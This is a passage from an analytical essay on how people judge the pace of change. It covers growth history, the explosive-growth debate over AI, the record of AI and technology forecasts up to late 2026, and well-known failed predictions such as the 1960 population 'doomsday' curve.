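People learn what is normal mostly from recent decades, but what they learn depends on where they live. In an economy where income per person grows 2% a year, it rises 1.8-fold in 30 years. At 7% a year, roughly South Korea's rate during its fastest decades, it rises almost eightfold. Two equally observant people can therefore have very different ideas of how much a country changes in a generation, each accurate for their own country.

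Learning from experience also works only under certain conditions. Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein described them in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a kind of adversarial collaboration. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for the same signs to go with the same outcomes, and if the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses who look after premature babies meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. People can feel just as sure when the conditions are missing, so confidence is a poor guide to whether they are met.

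Bob's sense that next year will be much like this year meets these conditions fairly well, since he has been able to check it every year of his adult life, but his sense that no great break is coming does not meet them. Suppose a break as large as the Industrial Revolution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any given year. Someone with 40 years of adult memories then has a 96% chance of never having seen one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 200, that figure is still 82%. Forty ordinary years are therefore only 1.17 times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher one, so they provide almost no evidence about which rate is correct.

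Bertrand Russell made a similar point in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with the example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. The chicken has excellent evidence about the owner's daily habits but none about why he keeps chickens.

Alice's intuitions are no better trained. She has never seen a society lose control of its machines, so she has had no feedback on her sense that this is the natural result of building something cleverer than people. Kahneman and Klein's conditions give both of them reason to rely less on how a scenario feels and more on evidence they can examine.

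### Two lessons from the growth record

Predictions of growth based on economic history depend on how far back one looks. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, the economist Matt Clancy points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers all arrived during this period, yet are hard to spot on a chart of growth. Someone who studies this record would reasonably expect growth to stay at about 2% after the next great technology too.

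Over many thousands of years, growth has sped up enormously. Robin Hanson, the co-author of *Are Disagreements Honest?*, divided the past into a few periods of steady growth in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). These are approximate figures for the three main ones:

| Way of life | Time for the world economy to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 225,000 years | 0.0003% |
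| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% |

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If it sped up by similar factors again, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson considered this pattern only weak evidence that a new period could begin within a century, since it is based on two transitions.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and before modern times better techniques mostly fed more people instead of making them richer. The growth rate of the population, L, was then proportional to its size:

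dL/dt = gL²

Under this equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years. No real population can keep growing like that, so the pattern has to break. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve of this type, with randomness added, to estimates of world output. The median simulation reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the economy is prone to instability, not as a literal forecast.

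The Industrial Revolution also shows how badly a long record can mislead. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that any gain in the food supply would lead to more births until most people were poor again. This described the previous several thousand years fairly well, but Britain was then beginning to escape the pattern, and living standards there rose during most of the next two centuries.

### Objections to the ancient figures

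Nobody measured economic output in periods as early as 5000 BC, and in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration in growth. He also argues that the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off event with its own causes.

Estimates of early world population vary widely, from about 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from about 170 million to 400 million for AD 1. These ranges imply that the population grew by between 0.028% and 0.06% a year over that time. Even the higher rate is about a fiftieth of recent growth in world output, so errors of this size can't explain away the overall acceleration.

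It can be hard to tell what shape past growth took, and the shape matters a great deal for AI. If growth sped up smoothly because of a feedback between people and ideas, then restoring that feedback should speed it up again. If history instead contains two separate jumps in about 10,000 years, the base rate is one per 5,000 years, or about a 2% chance of another this century. As with Laplace's rule, the answer depends on the unit of counting. Measured in doublings of the economy, farming lasted for eight or nine and industry has had about seven, so another transition could be fairly close.

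### Whether AI would restart the acceleration

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, who also devised the prior based on the person isolated since 1956, explains both records with the same theory. Greater output used to mean more people, and more people meant more ideas. From the late nineteenth century, families in the richest countries had fewer children as they became wealthier, so greater output stopped producing more people and growth levelled off. AI that could do people's work would restore the connection, because extra output could be turned into chips much faster than into people. He defines explosive growth as world output growing more than 30% a year, and concludes that it is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

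Ege Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar view in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive on their own, but that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted.

In a debate the same year, Clancy and Besiroglu both estimated the probability of explosive growth, which they defined as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, or roughly 20% a year, for at least a decade. Assuming that AI can do the vast majority of the tasks people do, Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%. Besiroglu's odds were therefore between 7 and 17 times Clancy's, a much smaller gap than the one between the two camps of 2023.

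Clancy's case draws on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose that 2% growth requires inventors to complete every task on a long list each year. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, and the people who did them move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and takes half as long, so progress doubles. But inventing also gets harder, so each task needs 1% more hours every year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects roughly cancel, and growth stays at 2%. At that rate, machines would take over about 63% of the tasks in a century without any change in growth, which resembles what happened in the twentieth century.

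The same arithmetic also shows what would have to be different for growth to explode. These are the growth rates at the end of the period if automation happens over a century or over 20 years:

| Share of tasks automated | Over 100 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 75% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 7.4% | 16% |
| 99% | 74% | 164% |

The figures in the bottom row are too extreme to take literally, but the pattern shows that growth depends heavily on how quickly automation happens, and even more on how few tasks are left for people at the end. A small disagreement about the last tenth of the work can therefore lead to a huge disagreement about growth.

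Besiroglu thinks the model is too strict because it doesn't let extra machines make up for scarce people. Besiroglu estimates that with 75% of tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers might match the effect of doubling every human input, and that a tenfold increase is easy to achieve when workers are computations on chips. Clancy replies that people could also have built any number of cranes and industrial robots in the past, yet growth stayed steady.

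Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, some jobs can only be learned through a slow apprenticeship, audiences want live musicians, and doctors need licences. Politicians and advertisers might use AI mainly to cancel out their rivals' efforts. Besiroglu answers that many delays could shrink, since engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of testing one a year. Clancy concedes that no single bottleneck would be enough, but bets that together they would be.

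Near the end, Clancy links doubts about the forecast to doubts about AI. If reasoning were good enough to predict a transformed economy far outside past experience, a machine that could reason much more than we can would be powerful. If it isn't, AI will probably have less effect than many people expect. This may help explain why people who distrust long theoretical arguments also tend to expect less from AI. The link is weak, though, because an AI system could become powerful by running a great many experiments.

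Epoch AI's GATE model supports Besiroglu's side and also shows why Clancy distrusts such models. In its default simulation, described in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks. When they added obstacles such as uncertain investors and workers who can't change jobs, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. But the default version also predicted 23% growth in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The model counts a task as automated when AI is capable of it, whether or not anyone uses it, so it leaves out slow adoption. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people shouldn't be confident that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

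### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

Forecasts that have already met their outcomes give a more direct test of people's sense of the normal pace. The Persuasion Tournament's resolved questions include four on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these are the probabilities that participants had given to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
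| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. How much this should raise our trust in the experts depends on whether the four surprises were independent. If they were, the results were about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If all four came from the same unexpected jump in the ability of language models, the ratio is closer to 2.5.

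On green technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their more accurate AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

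Across all the resolved questions, both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly.

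Extending a trend can produce a very bold forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland forecasts driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. He assumes it will double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, a 64-fold rise in six years. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which requires the share to triple each year. Bob can therefore reject Alice's scenario and still expect enormous change, if he means that current rates will continue and not that things will stay as they are.

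Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk, so none of this helps Alice or Bob decide whose view of 2100 to trust.

### Twenty-five years ahead

The longest formal test of expert forecasts covers 25 years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on borders.

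This is some evidence that people can know something about the world 25 years ahead. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Someone who expected most countries to stay as they were would have done well, so the study provides little evidence about whether anyone can foresee a break. It also suggests that knowledge of one subject's long-range future may not carry over to a related subject.

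### A mathematical proof arrives early

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave at least 50%.

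Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the flow of fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he developed with Claude, the company's AI model. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that two independent groups confirmed it the day after its release.

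The panel's question may still resolve as "no" for 2027, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge will get the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

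A panelist could give a low forecast because of the rules or because of the technology, and only the first reason has held up. Some panelists with low forecasts argued that current AI could not produce the new concepts these problems require, or that AI would need an entirely new design. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. His timing was nearly right, although a different company was the first to solve one.

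Other forecasts had the same fault. On a stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and its proof to be peer-reviewed, the median in mid-2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. Mayland came close to identifying the cause when he warned himself that problems that are extremely hard for people might be fairly easy for a machine with enormous computing power. He tried not to let the feeling of difficulty influence his forecast too much.

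Mathematicians know a great deal about which ideas are promising because they find out when an idea fails, but they get no such feedback on when a machine will solve a problem. In October, OpenAI's model proved an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said, "[I] never thought I'd see that proved in my lifetime".

AI may not be equally close to mastering other kinds of work. A computer can check a proof, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Work that can't be scored automatically is harder to train for, and Understanding AI points out that a model might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

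### Task lengths and real work

The panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. An AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed with a given probability, here 80%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of December.

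The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had reported in 2025 for the previous six years. Among more recent models, the length had doubled roughly every four months, and at that rate the panel should have expected about 6.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours 18 days into the survey, so panelists who had assumed the older trend probably forecast too low.

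The measure is also uncertain. METR calls its estimates unreliable above 16 hours because its tests contain too few long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that one model's estimate of 12 hours at 50% success had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart doesn't mean steady gains in ability, and past progress along it may not predict future progress well.

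Researchers who extend trends can also guess too low. Using data up to April 2026, one team predicted that by 2028 AI could solve, without writing out any reasoning, problems that take a person 7 minutes, and by the end of the decade, problems that take 30 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that when the team tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few months later, their rough estimate was 15 to 40 minutes.

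Results on real work are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its AI agents' success rate on the company's research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but these rates are still far below the 80% that the panel forecast for 3.4-hour benchmark tasks. Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts and performance on real work is widening. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

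METR's newer tests show the same difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, the researchers judged none of them useful.

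### What the two camps expected together

The joint statement of November 2025 by the *AI 2027* team and the two critics behind *AI as Normal Technology* is another chance to check expectations, because people with opposite long-term views had signed the same ones. This is how some of the predictions in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* stood a year later:

| Expected in November 2025 | By early December 2026 |
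|---|---|
| AI might beat experts on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course, with METR and others running short of hard tasks |
| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029 | Consistent with the results on real work |
| In early 2029, AI won't be able to discover new science independently | In doubt after the proofs in mathematics |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but a signatory now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 |

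It is debatable whether the Riemann proof counts as independent discovery. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue and Claude developed the arguments. By the end Claude was far ahead of him, and he admits that he doesn't yet understand the whole proof. A person did choose the problem and the general direction, but the expectation was for 2029, and much of it has already proved wrong.

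The signatory is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. His median for strong AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared in April 2025 and 2030 that November. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". His date has moved both later and earlier, which is a better sign than if it had always moved the same way, because it suggests that he responds to evidence. The changes also show how loosely anyone should hold such a date.

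He was probably moved by METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Only that spring, Second Thoughts had reported the *AI 2027* team's estimates that events were moving at 65% of the predicted pace and that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as forecast. The team attributed the 17% mainly to a change in its view of where things stood in April 2025.

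Outsiders can't check how convincing the new study is, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting an earlier failure, since the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Carlsmith described this pattern, in which people change their views only when they see what they had already been told.

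### Revolutions that did not come

A list of only the changes people failed to foresee can mislead, because many predicted upheavals never happened. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected the next generation to have electricity "too cheap to meter". In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Driverless cars have since arrived, but four years after Musk's deadline they made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips, the share Mayland started from.

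Anyone can collect such failures, or examples of sceptics who were wrong, so a list of predictions made in advance is better evidence. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to judge them. The panel found that fewer than half had happened on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

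That difference helps Alice's case, because AI belongs to the field where bold forecasts did best. But Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do came from the same field and decade. Forecasters of the time were much better at predicting cheaper, faster and more widely connected computers than at predicting computers that think.

The most relevant failure came due three weeks ago. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted world population over the previous two thousand years with a curve that reached infinity on that day:

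population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

The curve is nearly the same as the one Kremer's model produces. The forecast did well for 30 years after publication, with the real population even slightly ahead of it. But the mechanism behind it had already begun to fail, because the population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell as people in more countries had smaller families. Anyone who judged the forecast only by how well it matched the latest totals would have noticed the problem decades late.

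The case for explosive growth from AI depends on a similar mechanism, in which output buys chips, chips do the work of people, and that work produces more output. These steps are easier to observe than birth rates were. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, so at least one company is using AI labour on a large scale. Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about the last step, whether such labour will raise the output of the whole economy or be held back by the tasks that still need people.
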